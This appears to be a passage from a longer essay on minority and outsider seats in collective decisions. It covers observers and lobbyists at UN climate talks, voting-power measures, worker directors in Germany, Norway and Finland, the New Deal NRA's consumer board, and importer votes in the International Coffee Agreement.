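The UN climate convention (UNFCCC) holds a conference of governments, or COP, every year. It has nine recognised groupings of NGOs, called constituencies, including business, environmental groups, trade unions, indigenous peoples and youth. UNFCCC's *COP24 observer guide*, written for the 2018 conference in Poland, sets out what accredited observers may attend:

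| Meeting | What happens there | Can observers attend? |
|---|---|---|
| Plenary | General statements, rarely any negotiation | Yes |
| Contact group | Negotiation on one agenda item | Yes, unless a third of the governments present object; the chair can also close it at any time |
| Informal consultations | Work on draft text | Perhaps the first and last meetings, if governments agree |
| "Informal informals" | Contentious issues and detailed drafting | No |

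Observers' access tends to shrink as the bargaining becomes more serious, and they have complained about this for years. In 2012 Climate Action Network's *On The Outside Looking In* thanked delegates for their kind words about civil society, but pointed out that observers often couldn't enter the rooms where the real negotiations took place. It made a modest request, that governments in those rooms make their colleagues give a compelling reason for excluding observers.

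Admission as an observer doesn't guarantee a seat in the negotiations. UNFCCC's *Arrangements for intergovernmental meetings* (2026), a note by the convention's secretariat, counts 4,081 admitted observer organisations at the end of 2025 and about 1,250 pending applications. The 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, registered 11,072 observer participants. The secretariat allots each constituency one seat in negotiation meetings, so one person may represent every environmental group. During the talks on how to carry out the Paris Agreement, the limit was two per constituency, and Climate Action Network complained in its bulletin, ECO, that 99 percent of observers were "left out in the cold". About 65 percent of observer organisations attend only one session, which gives them little time to learn where the bargaining happens or make themselves useful.

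In its note, the secretariat lists, among other activity, 136 interventions by observers in plenary meetings and 495 submissions to the body that supervises a carbon market, many from observers. But it concedes that opportunities for substantive engagement haven't kept up with the number of observers. Most of the entries are also counts of participation, the kind of measure Arnstein criticized. The entries about particular forums are more promising. For example, representatives of every constituency could attend and speak at all the negotiating sessions on that carbon market in 2024 and 2025, though the note doesn't identify any rule that changed as a result.

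Observers contribute most clearly by informing people outside the room. The UNFCCC's guide refers newcomers to daily reports by observers, including ECO, the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin* and updates from Third World Network. These help journalists, campaigners and small delegations, which can't follow every meeting at once. Observers can also report which government took which position. The UNFCCC's draft conclusions on conference arrangements from June 2026 welcome a "rich exchange of views" among governments without saying whose views they were. When governments discussed the same agenda item in Bonn in 2016, Hilary Chiew reported for Third World Network that Ecuador wanted rules for observers and a distinction for those with commercial interests, and that Guatemala had raised conflicts of interest. Third World Network then described an argument of nearly an hour, in which the United States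 and Australia said that nobody clearly understood conflicts of interest and that the move was meant to restrict participation. Developed countries thought a workshop the next year would be enough.

A reader in Sydney could therefore find out what the Australian government had said and complain to it. But the publicity doesn't seem to have settled the matter, since campaigners were still asking for a conflict-of-interest policy ten years later.

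### Industry with the same badges

The business constituency has the same formal rights as the others, and companies can also get in through governments. *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026), by the campaign coalition Kick Big Polluters Out, covers the provisional list of participants for COP31, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. It identifies 103 companies and trade associations on the list that InfluenceMap, a think tank that scores lobbying, rates as obstructing climate policy or notably out of line with it. Sixty of them are from the fossil-fuel industry.

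The coalition found that 222 of these groups' delegates had "Party overflow" badges, which governments give to guests outside their official teams. NGOs brought another 203, the Turkish hosts brought 45, and 31 were on countries' official negotiating delegations. That makes 501 people if the coalition counted nobody twice. They include bankers and staff of technology and food companies, so not all 501 were fossil-fuel delegates.

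It also can't be compared with the coalition's earlier figures, which counted individual fossil-fuel lobbyists. Global Witness' *Record number of fossil fuel lobbyists granted access to COP28 climate talks* gives 2,456 for Dubai in 2023, and its release on COP29 gives 1,773 for Baku in 2024. The Wire reports 1,602 for Belém in 2025, or one participant in 25. That was fewer than in Baku, but Kick Big Polluters Out calculated that lobbyists' share of participants had risen by 12 percent.

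All these numbers come from campaigners who want the lobbyists out, and they depend heavily on definitions. *Polluting Industries Swarm COP31, Outnumber Climate-Vulnerable Nations* (Anderson, 2026) cites a separate count of 50 fossil-fuel representatives on Italy's delegation, up from 12 the year before. This is more than the coalition found on all the official negotiating delegations together, so the two counts must have used different criteria. Participant lists can also omit people's connections. Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026) reports that, according to Transparency International, 19 percent of participants on national delegations hadn't disclosed their relationship with the delegation. The UNFCCC secretariat has warned that some admitted observer organisations were helping to sell business packages by promising customers places from their quotas.

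An oil company representative told Down To Earth that the industry came to encourage engagement and help find practical alternatives. The outlet adds that attendance alone doesn't show influence, which is also true of environmental groups. But the 31 people on negotiating delegations can enter meetings closed to observers if their government takes them in. Companies also need publicity less. An oil company can use early knowledge of a draft without telling anyone, whereas a youth group with the same knowledge has to find someone who can act on it.

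### From information to better terms

The end of COP31 shows that having information can bring little influence. On what was meant to be the last day, observer groups told the press who they blamed. The representative of the women and gender constituency accused Norway, the UK, Canada, Japan, Australia, Turkey and others of blocking progress, according to Carbon Brief's *Civil society hits out at ‘terrible COP’ that is ‘abject failure’* (2026). *Saudi Arabia's influence loomed large over failed COP31 deal* (2026), a Reuters report, says that negotiators mainly blamed Saudi Arabia for resisting any mention of fossil fuels, and that they said Saudi officials had regular access to the conference presidency while others struggled to get meetings. The presidency denied giving anyone preferential treatment.

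Around 130 countries backed a letter insisting that the text mention a transition away from fossil fuels. The next draft largely left this out, and the conference ended without a political agreement for the first time since 2009. Observers didn't get what they wanted, but neither did most of the governments, which had full seats, so the case is weak evidence against observers in particular. It suggests that shaming works poorly on a government whose own public isn't asking for a different policy. The EU's climate commissioner had said publicly that there would be "a good deal" or "no deal". This may have been the posturing Stasavage describes, or the EU might have refused the text in private too.

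Trade disputes offer better evidence that a third party's presence can change terms. When one member of the World Trade Organization accuses another of breaking the rules, the two first consult in private and can settle at that stage. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* compared trade in the disputed products after cases from 1995 onwards. Private settlements tended to favour the complaining country over other exporters of the same product. That advantage disappeared when a ruling made the facts public, and it was smaller when other countries joined the case as third parties.

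Those third parties had no vote on the settlement, but they were governments with trade lawyers and a direct interest in the product, and each could bring its own complaint if it disliked the deal. Countries also choose which cases to join, and those cases may differ from the rest in other ways. So the study supports letting affected people observe, but mainly when they can also sue.

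## When a minority vote changes a decision

A board member with a vote can act on what she learns, while an observer depends on other people to do so. But the member's vote matters only when the others can't settle the question without it.

On a board of seven insiders and two outsiders that needs five yes votes to pass a motion, an outsider's vote is pivotal, meaning that it decides the result, when exactly four of the other eight members vote yes. Those eight can vote in 256 ways, 70 of which contain exactly four yes votes. So if all nine vote independently, as if each tossed a coin, every member, insider or outsider, is pivotal 27 percent of the time. But if the seven insiders always vote as a bloc, they win every time, and the outsiders are never pivotal.

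This percentage is the Banzhaf measure of voting power. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, used the idea in the 1960s to argue that some members of a county board in New York had votes but no power. For one member of a board of n people, it is:

combinations of the others' votes in which she is pivotal ÷ 2^(n − 1)

Extra seats help outsiders little when the insiders vote as a bloc. If two of the seven insiders gave up their seats to outsiders, the other five could still pass anything they agreed on. A split among the insiders helps outsiders far more. Suppose the original seven divide into a bloc of four and a bloc of three. The four need only one outsider to win, and the three need both. If each bloc counts as a single voter, each outsider is pivotal in two of the eight combinations of the others' votes, or 25 percent. The bloc of three is pivotal equally often, so one outsider has as much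 power as three insiders voting together.

The measure is based on voting rules and does not account for voters' preferences, so an outsider who always agrees with the insiders gets the same score as one who opposes them.

### Thresholds, chambers and agendas

The chance that one of the two outsiders is pivotal depends heavily on the voting rule. The table gives that chance, assuming the outsiders vote independently of each other.

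| Votes needed to pass a proposal | Insiders vote independently | Insiders vote as a bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Five of nine | 27% | 0% |
| Eight of nine | 3% | 25% |
| All nine | 0.4% | 25% |
| A majority of insiders and a majority of outsiders | 25% | 25% |

If seven insiders vote as a bloc, raising the threshold from five votes to seven does nothing for the outsiders. At eight votes the bloc needs one of the two outsiders, and at nine it needs both. The Banzhaf measure is 25 percent in both cases, but it doesn't reflect that when one outsider is enough, the insiders can go to whichever is easier to persuade or, as at Volkswagen, to pay.

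A high voting threshold also favours whatever happens when no proposal passes. On a board that runs the weedkiller pact, it would let outsiders block a new price clause but make an existing one harder to remove.

The last row of the table shows chamber voting, in which a decision needs a majority within each group. With only two outsiders, a majority requires both of them, so each has a veto. An insider's vote matters only if the other six insiders split evenly and both outsiders vote in favour, which happens about 8 percent of the time if everyone votes independently. Each outsider therefore has about three times the power of an insider, although the insiders have more than three times as many seats.

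Chamber voting makes it harder to pass any proposal. If votes were coin tosses, a simple majority rule would pass half of all proposals, while this rule would pass one in eight. It also matters who decides which group a member belongs to. If a patient group that depends on drug company funding counts as an outsider, the companies may in effect have votes in both chambers.

This arithmetic leaves out the choice of what to vote on. A chair who controls the agenda can make members choose between the weedkiller pact with its price clause and no pact at all. Outsiders who fear for the groundwater will vote for the pact, and their votes may well be pivotal, but they cannot vote for a delay without the clause. The Indonesian villagers in Olken's study had much the same problem when they could choose only from projects already on the list. A right to put items on the agenda can therefore be worth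 more to outsiders than another vote. Even if their proposal loses, each insider has to take a position on it, which published minutes would show.

### Worker directors in Germany

Workers' seats on company boards are useful for studying the effects of a minority vote, because several countries have changed their laws in ways that allow fair comparisons.

Large German companies have an executive board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints the executives, sets their pay, can dismiss them, and often has to approve large investments. In companies with 501 to 2,000 employees, workers elect a third of the supervisory board. Above 2,000 they elect half, but the chair, who generally represents the shareholders, can break ties. This is called quasi-parity. Full parity has existed since 1951, but only in coal, steel and mining companies with more than 1,000 employees.

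If a board of nine has three worker directors, they can win a vote only if two of the six shareholder representatives vote with them. On a quasi-parity board of twelve, the workers need only one, but if the shareholder representatives stay united, the chair's casting vote gives them the majority.

Since these rules depend on size, comparing companies with and without worker directors would confuse the effect of the directors with the effect of size. A political compromise in 1994 created a better comparison. Until then, nearly all stock corporations of any size had to give workers a third of the seats. The government wanted to end this for companies with up to 500 employees, and the opposition wanted to keep it. They agreed that existing companies of that size would keep their worker directors permanently and that those incorporated from 10 August 1994 wouldn't have any.

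Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (*Labor in the Boardroom*, 2021) compared companies incorporated just before and just after the reform. Their main sample has 229 stock corporations incorporated within two years of the cutoff. They also used more than 12,000 limited liability companies, which the reform didn't affect, to check whether older and younger companies differed for other reasons. The law did change who sat on boards. In a separate set of listed companies with no more than 500 employees, workers held about 30 percent of the board seats in the older companies and 3 percent in the younger ones.

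Worker directors hardly changed pay. Jäger and colleagues estimated each company's pay premium, which is how much more it pays than other employers would pay the same workers. The premium was 0.4 to 2.3 percent higher with worker directors, but none of these estimates was clearly different from zero. A small gain is still possible, but the simplest comparison rules out gains above about 4 percent, well below the gap of roughly 10 to 20 percent between union and non-union workers in the United States.

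The data don't support another possible explanation for flat pay, that workers took a bigger share of a smaller company. Nor do they support the 1979 prediction by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling that workers with control rights would consume the firm's assets and investors would stay away. Worker directors didn't raise the share of a company's output that went to wages. When a company produced 10 percent more per worker, it paid about 0.7 percent more, and this link was about the same with worker directors as without.

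If anything, the companies with worker directors invested more. NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020), which summarizes an earlier version of the study, reports long-term capital stocks 40 to 50 percent larger. The final version's point estimates are about that size or larger, but the margins of error for total capital are wide enough to include zero. The evidence of an increase is somewhat firmer for capital per worker. The 40 to 50 percent figure is too uncertain to treat as a measurement, but a large fall in investment looks unlikely.

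The sample consists mainly of small companies, typically with around 50 employees. A worker director there may have a very different job from one at Siemens.

### Norway and Finland

Norwegian companies have a single board, so worker directors sit closer to the management of the business than they do in Germany. *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) used records from 2004 to 2014 on about 1.5 million workers and 128,000 firms.

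Workers who moved from a firm without worker directors to one with them gained about 4 percent in wages, compared with those who moved between two firms without them. Workers who moved the other way lost about 3 percent. Firms with worker directors also protected wages better in bad years. When a firm's value added fell by 10 percent, wages fell by 0.9 percent in firms without worker directors and by 0.2 percent in firms with them.

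Norwegian workers gain the right to a director when their firm reaches a certain size, so Blandhol and colleagues compared firms just above and just below that size. The share of firms with worker directors jumps at the threshold, but wages don't. Wages also didn't change significantly in the years after a firm took on its first worker director. Firms with worker directors tend to be bigger and more unionised, and the advantages of working in one disappeared once the researchers accounted for size and union membership. A worker may therefore benefit from joining such a firm, but a law that put a worker on her current firm's board probably wouldn't raise her pay.

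A 1991 Finnish law gave workers a weaker right to representation in firms with at least 150 employees. Each firm could negotiate the form with its staff. If they couldn't agree, the workers could claim a fifth of the seats on one of the firm's boards or in its management group, whichever the firm chose. Their representatives still had no say over wages, strikes, or the hiring and pay of managers.

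A 1992 survey found that 81 percent of firms with 150 to 199 employees had set up worker representation or planned to, though some had done so before the law. Representatives usually sat on the management team, where fewer than 2 percent of firms gave them a vote. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) could therefore study the effect of a seat that brings mostly communication and very little power.

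Harju and colleagues compared firms that had 150 to 250 employees in 1988 with firms that had 50 to 149, before and after the law. In their preferred estimates, output per worker rose by about 7 percent and wages by about 2.4 percent, with larger wage gains among the lower-paid. The share of workers who left a firm each year without a new job, a proxy for layoffs, fell by 2.2 percentage points from around 16 percent. Workers were about as likely as before to leave for another employer, and took about as much sick leave.

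By 1991 many of the firms had moved above or below the threshold of 150. Adjusting for this makes the estimated effects on output and layoffs about two to two and a half times as large.

The fall in layoffs was the only effect that stayed clearly significant after Harju and colleagues allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested. They estimate a fall of 2.2 points when they compare each firm with its own past, but only 0.2 to 0.6 points, which could easily be chance, when they leave that step out. The law also took effect at the start of a severe recession, when unemployment rose from 3.5 to about 16.5 percent. Harju and colleagues adjusted for the recession's effects on different industries, but there were still more layoffs to prevent than in a normal decade.

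### Why pay moved so little

*What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) reviewed the evidence on codetermination, which gives workers a part in running companies. They concluded that its effects on workers and firms are zero or small and positive, though moderate gains in productivity, wages and job stability are possible. They also looked at countries before and after reforms between the 1960s and the 2010s, and found no effect on the economy or on relations between employers and workers.

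A simple explanation is that the workers didn't have enough votes. *Labor in the Boardroom* points out that German owners always keep a majority. It also cites a theory by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole in which a minority gets real authority only over matters the majority doesn't much care about, which would exclude wages because owners care about them.

Most votes on German supervisory boards are reportedly unanimous. Worker directors might win concessions before the vote, or they might see no point in opposing a decision they can't block. The wage data help distinguish these explanations, because a concession on pay would show up in wages however the directors obtained it.

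If a lack of votes limited a minority's influence, more votes should produce bigger effects, but the evidence is mixed. Going from a third of the seats to quasi-parity still leaves a united shareholder side in control, so the extra seats should change little. Studies of firms around the 2,000-employee threshold for quasi-parity disagree about the effect on wages, with estimates ranging from a fall of about 3 percent to a rise of nearly 7 percent.

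Full parity removes the shareholders' majority. According to *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jan Svejnar estimated in 1981 that it had raised wages in coal, steel and mining by 6 percent. Higher wages fit well with the loss of that majority, but Svejnar had only average wages for whole industries, so anything else that favoured miners and steelworkers after 1951 could have produced some of the difference.

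The Finnish evidence doesn't fit this explanation well. Worker representatives in Finland mostly had no vote, yet the estimated wage gain there is at least as large as in Germany, although the estimates are too imprecise to rank the two countries. A shortage of votes can explain why German worker directors didn't win higher pay, but not why Finnish firms may have laid off fewer people.

Worker directors may also want much of what the owners want. In Germany they have a legal duty to the company, and observers usually describe them as moderate. Berthold Huber, a worker representative on the board of Siemens, told a newspaper in 2004 that shared governance was about protecting the company's long-term future through investment and innovation. A director who thinks this way will give up a pay rise to get a new production line, which fits the German figures on capital. If her fellow workers want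 the same thing, she is still representing them and has not been captured by the owners.

Owners' behaviour supports this reading up to a point. German founders generally didn't delay incorporation until after the cutoff, though the compromise left them little time to do so. Finnish firms didn't keep their staff just below 150 to avoid the law. In an older German survey, firms generally accepted worker directors and valued what they knew about the business. The largest German unions had opposed the one-third rule after the war because they thought it favoured the owners.

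But owners would also tolerate a director who opposed them and always lost. The two explanations are hard to separate with wage data alone, and both could be true of the same boardroom. When Harju and colleagues surveyed 111 Finnish worker representatives in 2020, the goals they most often called important were good working conditions and avoiding layoffs, followed closely by good salaries. Fewer than a fifth thought they could influence wages, and fewer than one in twenty thought they could influence strategic decisions on production, outsourcing or investment. These representatives wanted more than they could get, so shared aims can't be the full explanation in Finland.

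Another possible explanation is that unions and works councils had left nothing for worker directors to win. German unions negotiate minimum pay for whole industries, and works councils deal with management inside each workplace. If this explanation is right, worker directors should matter more where unions and councils are weaker. *Labor in the Boardroom* tested this by grouping companies by industry. The directors' effect on the pay premium was still close to zero in industries where relatively few workplaces had collective agreements. The effect looked slightly larger where works councils were more common, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts, though the difference could be chance.

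Most of the Finnish firms in the study already had shop-floor representatives before 1991. These might have been doing the job of the representatives added by the 1991 law, which would have hidden the law's effect. When Finland extended mandatory shop-floor representation to firms with 20 to 29 employees in 2008, wages, productivity and firm survival barely changed. This suggests that shop-floor representatives achieve little by themselves, so they are unlikely to have hidden a large effect. The comparison is imperfect because a firm of 25 people needs less help with communication than a firm of 200.

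These tests are evidence against the idea that formal institutions crowd each other out within a country. They are weaker evidence against a broader explanation, one of several that Jäger, Noy and Schoefer offer, that managers in countries with worker directors tend to listen to workers anyway. Finnish workers report more say at work than workers anywhere else in Europe, but Finnish worker representatives rank near the bottom for influence over major decisions. A law that gave workers a board seat might do more in a country such as the United States, where relations between managers and workers are more adversarial, or it might do less if managers there moved the real discussions elsewhere.

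For wages, a lack of voting power seems to me the most convincing explanation, and shared aims are almost as convincing. On this evidence, a minority seat is a poor way to take money from a united majority.

### Information and delay

A voting member normally gets the board's papers and may value them more than the vote. German worker directors who also sit on a works council say that what they learn on the board gives them an advantage on the council. An owner will find it harder to tell someone who has seen the accounts that the company can't afford a pay rise.

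Information can also help both sides. Harju and colleagues use a theory by the economist James Malcomson to explain the fall in layoffs. Suppose a factory's orders drop by a fifth. The manager would keep everyone on if they accepted a four-day week for a while. But a manager with plenty of orders could make the same claim to save on wages, so the workers refuse, and the factory lays off 20 people. A workers' representative who has seen the order book can confirm to her colleagues that orders have fallen. She doesn't need to outvote anyone, but the workers have to trust her.

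Representatives also pass information from staff to managers. One Finnish representative said that managers wanted to talk to her because they felt cut off from the staff. Another said, "we can't make any decisions, everything comes already decided". She could still have helped her colleagues by telling them about decisions early enough for them to prepare, but she had no influence over the agenda.

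Outsiders can sometimes use a seat to slow a decision that they can't stop. Finnish shop-floor representatives can delay some changes while the firm consults them, though the employer makes the final decision. If closing a workshop would save a firm €100,000 a month, a three-month delay would cost it €300,000, so it might offer retraining or better severance pay in return for an early agreement. But a firm that expects the delay can start the process three months sooner, and then it has no reason to offer anything.

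## Consumer seats inside legal cartels and professional boards

A worker on a company board can usually tell whether a plan will hurt her colleagues, because it will show in their pay or hours. Someone who represents customers has a harder job, especially when judging an agreement about prices. Even so, governments have relied on consumer seats when they let competitors coordinate in ways that would normally be illegal. The United States did this for most of its industry in 1933, and coffee-trading countries did something similar by treaty from 1962. American states do it today for dentists, barbers and many other occupations whose members help decide who may compete with them.

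### The National Recovery Administration

In June 1933, with the Depression near its worst, Congress let competitors in each industry draft a "code of fair competition" and submit it to a new agency, the National Recovery Administration (NRA), for approval. The codes covered wages, hours and business practices, and many also covered prices or production. Congress suspended the antitrust laws for the codes, as Hannon (2010) explains in *Clarence Darrow and the National Recovery Review Board*.

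Every code had to include a minimum wage, a limit on hours and a guarantee of the right to organise. Like the weedkiller pact, the codes therefore offered something to the public and something to the firms. Skocpol and Finegold (1982), in *State Capacity and Economic Intervention in the Early New Deal*, write that industrialists had been asking since late 1931 for looser antitrust laws and government-backed cooperation. The industrialists got most of what they wanted, and had even more control over running the programme than over writing the law. Skocpol and Finegold attribute this to a lack of state capacity. The government had few officials who understood the industries, so it depended on people from those industries.

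Three boards, representing industry, labour and consumers, advised the NRA on codes before it approved them, but none could block a code. Outsiders had even less say in the "code authority" that ran each approved code. The National Archives' *Records of the National Recovery Administration* counts 757 code authorities. The trade chose the members of each, and the government added one or two representatives who had no vote.

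Consumers rarely sat on these bodies. According to the North Carolina History Project's *National Recovery Administration*, fewer than 10 percent of code authorities had a labour representative and fewer than 2 percent ever had a consumer. Out of 757 authorities, that would be at most 75 and 15 respectively. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the entry doesn't identify who did the counting, and its publisher belongs to the John Locke Foundation, a free-market think tank. Still, low numbers are to be expected when the trade picks the members.

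### Good-hearted consumers

The industry board included the heads of General Electric, Standard Oil and General Motors, as Time's *Black & Blue Eagle* reported. The Consumers' Advisory Board was led by Mary Harriman Rumsey, a railway magnate's daughter who had founded the Junior League, a women's charity. She was a liberal who wanted strong protection against profiteering, and she soon fell out with a member of her board, the sociologist William Ogburn.

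Time's *Hot Applications*, from August 1933, describes a board almost at a standstill. Rumsey thought Ogburn favoured industry, and Ogburn thought her plans against profiteering were too spectacular. She asked Hugh Johnson, the retired general who ran the NRA, to remove him. Ogburn received a telegram transferring him to a job that turned out not to exist, and he resigned, complaining of amateur methods. Meanwhile, Johnson's wife was working unpaid in the board's complaints division. She may have been conscientious, but consumers with complaints about the NRA might have doubted her independence.

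Frances Perkins, Roosevelt's labour secretary and a friend of Rumsey's, said of the board in an oral history for Columbia University that "just a bunch of good-hearted consumers" had no way of telling whether a code would hurt consumers. Labour representatives could tell what a code would do to workers, she said, but its effect on consumers was very complicated. She and Rumsey decided that the board had to employ an economist.

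In another part of the Columbia University interview, she gives the loss leader as an example of a complicated question. A shop would sell three cakes of soap for five cents, at a loss, to bring people in, and they would also buy a toothbrush and a couple of light bulbs at the standard price or more. Johnson considered this unfair advertising, and the NRA pressed merchants to stop. Ending the practice would deprive careful shoppers of cheap soap but might keep impulsive ones from buying light bulbs they didn't want. The board would have needed the merchants' sales figures to know which effect was bigger.

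The economist Leon Henderson soon dominated the board's work, though he was there only part-time and kept returning to New York. He then left to join the NRA's management. Insiders have good reason to hire a capable outsider, and doing so weakens the consumers' side even if they intend no harm. Later in the Columbia University interview, Perkins says that Rumsey relied on Alexander Sachs when things came to a crisis. Johnson also relied heavily on Sachs, so the consumers' side was getting its economic advice from the agency it was supposed to advise.

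The labour board worked better, and Perkins gave much of the credit to its chairman, Leo Wolman. He was an economist himself, did not run a union, kept track of the codes and could tell important matters from minor ones. But she may have been too confident that labour could judge its own interests. A labour representative looking only at the wage clause would have approved the tobacco code, which raised wages substantially in North Carolina. According to the North Carolina History Project, companies then laid off unskilled workers, most of whom were black, and bought machines.

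Perkins was also recalling this years later, and she got at least one thing wrong. She thought Ogburn was still on the board when Rumsey died in December 1934, but Time had reported Ogburn's resignation more than a year earlier. In the same passage of the Columbia University interview, she remembered the board becoming more and more theoretical after Rumsey's death. Her general account of the board's confusion fits what Time reported in 1933.

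### What happened to objections to price-fixing

Some people in the NRA did understand the economics and objected early. *National Recovery*, a newspaper dispatch from September 1933, describes a hearing on the retail code. The agency's planning division, which included several noted economists, told the hearing that price-fixing would reduce consumption, bankrupt businesses and wreck the recovery programme.

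Many codes fixed prices anyway. In April 1934 a New Jersey court fined a tailor, Jacob Maged, $100 and sentenced him to thirty days in jail for pressing a suit for 35 cents when the code minimum was 40 cents. He served three days. At a hearing on the lumber code, an expert named Southworth presented an advisory board's recommendation to drop fixed minimum prices. The lumbermen applauded when the official in charge explained that Southworth didn't speak for the NRA, though some of their associations also wanted the price rules repealed.

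In June 1934 the NRA adopted a policy against price-fixing, but Johnson then announced that it applied only to future codes, and by that time most of industry already had one. Ellis Hawley describes this in *The New Deal and the Problem of Monopoly* (1966). The issue was still unsettled a few months later, when Time reported that 2,000 businessmen had filled an auditorium for a hearing on it.

As a customer, the government got faster results than the Consumers' Advisory Board. Its economic argument was no better, but it could change the rule. Many codes had "open price" provisions, under which firms filed their prices publicly. In its weekly bulletin, the National Recovery Administration (1934) announced an executive order of 29 June that let firms bidding for public contracts go up to 15 percent below their filed prices. A government office could then buy a $100 desk for $85, but the order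 did not help a household buying the same desk.

Small businesses also got a better hearing than consumers. Many of them survived by charging less than their big competitors, so minimum prices took away their main advantage. Two senators took up their complaints, and in March 1934 Roosevelt created a review board under the famous lawyer Clarence Darrow. Johnson expected the board to report to him. According to Hannon, when Darrow asked what would happen if the board found problems with the codes, Johnson said it should report those to him too, since "I am the big cheese here". Darrow went to the president and got an order that let the board report directly to the White House and use the NRA's records. He also turned down Johnson's offer of staff.

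In about four months, on a budget of $50,000, the board held 57 public hearings, reviewed 3,375 complaints and investigated 34 codes. It concluded that the codes promoted monopoly and that big business dominated them. One member, John Sinclair, refused to sign the report. He complained that the board had never hired experts in code law and economics, and that it had mostly heard one side. The administration held the report back for 17 days, which gave Johnson time to write a reply. Darrow also signed a separate paper calling for socialised ownership, and the NRA's supporters used it to discredit the rest.

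Darrow had the independence that Rumsey lacked, but Sinclair made much the same complaint about Darrow's board that Perkins made about Rumsey's. Darrow's board could also only recommend changes. The codes ended in May 1935, when the Supreme Court struck down the part of the act that made them mandatory, after a small poultry company had fought its prosecution up to that court. The company had standing and a possible remedy, and it could win on constitutional grounds without convincing anyone about the economics of prices.

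Consumers in the NRA were short of expertise, numbers and authority, and some of their representatives may not have been loyal to them. The shortage of authority seems to have mattered most. The planning division had expertise but failed to stop price-fixing. Johnson could have ignored the Consumers' Advisory Board's advice even if the board had been larger or had an economist to strengthen its objections.

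### Coffee importers with half the votes

Governments that imported coffee had far more power than Rumsey's board. For most of the period from 1962 to 1989, the International Coffee Agreement supported coffee prices by limiting how much each exporting country could sell. *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability* (Foli 1995) lists four such agreements, signed in 1962, 1968, 1976 and 1983. Importing countries belonged to this cartel too, and according to Global Coffee Report's *Information central*, they and the exporting countries have always had half the voting power each. The director of the International Coffee Organization gave this as a reason why it was never coffee's version of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel.

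Exporters and importers also voted separately on important matters. A coffee treaty that Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs (2007) published defines a "distributed" majority as a majority of the exporters' votes and a majority of the importers' votes, counted separately. This chamber voting gave the importers as a group a veto. For quotas, the agreement required two-thirds of the votes on each side.

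Each side had 1,000 votes to divide among its members, roughly in proportion to how much coffee they traded. The United States was entitled to 30 percent of the importers' votes in the early 1980s, according to a Senate Finance Committee hearing record. If all the importers voted, 334 votes could block a two-thirds majority, so the Americans needed only another 34 to stop a quota they disliked. No consumer representative in the NRA had comparable power to block a decision.

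Setting quotas meant deciding how much coffee to export in total and how to share it out. The total mattered most to coffee drinkers because it determined how scarce coffee would be. The exporters also fought over the shares. Bates and Lien (1984), in *A Note on the International Coffee Agreement*, treated the allocation for 1982 as a weighted voting game. They asked whether, under the rules, rational members would have accepted the allocations that passed and rejected those that failed.

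They measured each country's power with the Shapley value, a relative of the Banzhaf measure. Imagine that countries join a coalition one at a time, in random order. A country's Shapley value is the chance that its votes are the ones that complete the required majority. Algebraically, with N members in total:

Shapley value of country i = sum of (t − 1)! × (N − t)! ÷ N!

The sum covers every coalition, of whatever size t, that wins with country i and loses without it.

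In a hypothetical case, country A has 50 votes, B has 30 and C has 20, and a proposal needs more than two-thirds of the 100. A can win with either of the others, but B and C can't win together. The three can back the proposal in six different orders. A completes the majority in four of them, and B and C in one each. So A has half the votes and two-thirds of the power, while B's ten extra votes give it no advantage over C. If power determines quotas, B and C should get the same quota.

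In practice, a country's votes depended on its market share, the quotas largely fixed that share, and the votes helped decide the quotas. Bates and Lien therefore estimated these relationships together, assuming that votes took a year to catch up with exports. They concede in the published version, *On the operations of the International Coffee Agreement* (1985), that a major problem with the Shapley value is that it treats all coalitions as equally likely. Some countries are much more natural allies than others. The 1983 treaty even let several countries take part as a single member group, according to the text printed in the Dutch official gazette (Officiële Bekendmakingen, 1983).

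*Political Power in the International Coffee Organization*, another version of Bates and Lien's work, describes the agreement as politics replacing markets in allocating a scarce resource. Like the Banzhaf measure, the Shapley value leaves out what members want, so it can't explain why importers so often agreed to a quota that would raise coffee prices for their own citizens.

### Why importers voted for dearer coffee

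One stated aim of the 1976 agreement was to increase the purchasing power of exporting countries through prices (Officiële Bekendmakingen, 1976). The American government supported this aim for foreign policy reasons. At the Senate hearing, the administration argued that coffee provided more than half the export earnings of seven countries and between 20 and 50 percent for nine others, and that a predictable coffee market would give these countries some economic stability and, in many cases, political stability. During the Cold War, Washington worried about what might happen in poor countries without that stability.

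Krasner (1973), in *Business Government Relations*, found that some large roasters supported the agreement even though it didn't benefit the American coffee industry, and that Congress wouldn't have approved it without their support. The administration told the later hearing that the major importers saw the agreement as a way to secure stable supplies. A roaster can pass a higher price on to its customers if its competitors pay the same, so it may care more about predictability than about price.

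The United States also helped to enforce the quotas. Each exporting country had a reason to sell more than its share while the others held back, and coffee sold cheaply outside the agreement could end up in member countries. According to a Senate Finance Committee report from the 1960s, the American implementing bill would help exporters police the system by requiring certificates of origin or re-export for American coffee exports and re-exports, and by letting the president limit imports from countries outside the agreement in some circumstances. In return, the bill required the president to report to Congress each year, starting in January 1966, on coffee prices and on what the government and the coffee organisation had done to protect American consumers.

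The seat gave the American government power, but that power mostly helped the exporters. If each household paid an extra $5 a year for coffee, few people would complain to Congress, while a foreign minister whose country depended on coffee would certainly complain to the State Department. The American government also had interests other than cheap coffee, and some voters might have approved of helping poor farmers this way, though they weren't asked.

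The help may not have reached the farmers. Bohman and Jarvis (1999), in *The International Coffee Agreement*, estimated that quotas lowered the prices growers received in most producing countries. Governments, and the exporters they gave quota rights to, captured much of what growers lost. Since small farmers grow the coffee in most of these countries, Bohman and Jarvis concluded that incomes there probably became more unequal.

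An export quota can raise the world price of coffee while lowering the price growers receive. Suppose a country exports 100 bags at $100 each, all of which goes to growers. A quota then cuts exports to 80 bags and raises the world price to $130. The remaining 20 bags have no good market, so growers undercut one another until the price they receive falls to $70. Whoever holds the right to export makes $60 on each bag. The country as a whole earns $10,400 instead of $10,000, but growers and coffee drinkers are worse off.

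On that evidence, the governments in both chambers were not loyal to the growers and drinkers they represented. Neither group had its own seat, and both could lose from a deal that suited the governments. The importers had enough votes and authority, and the State Department could afford an economist.

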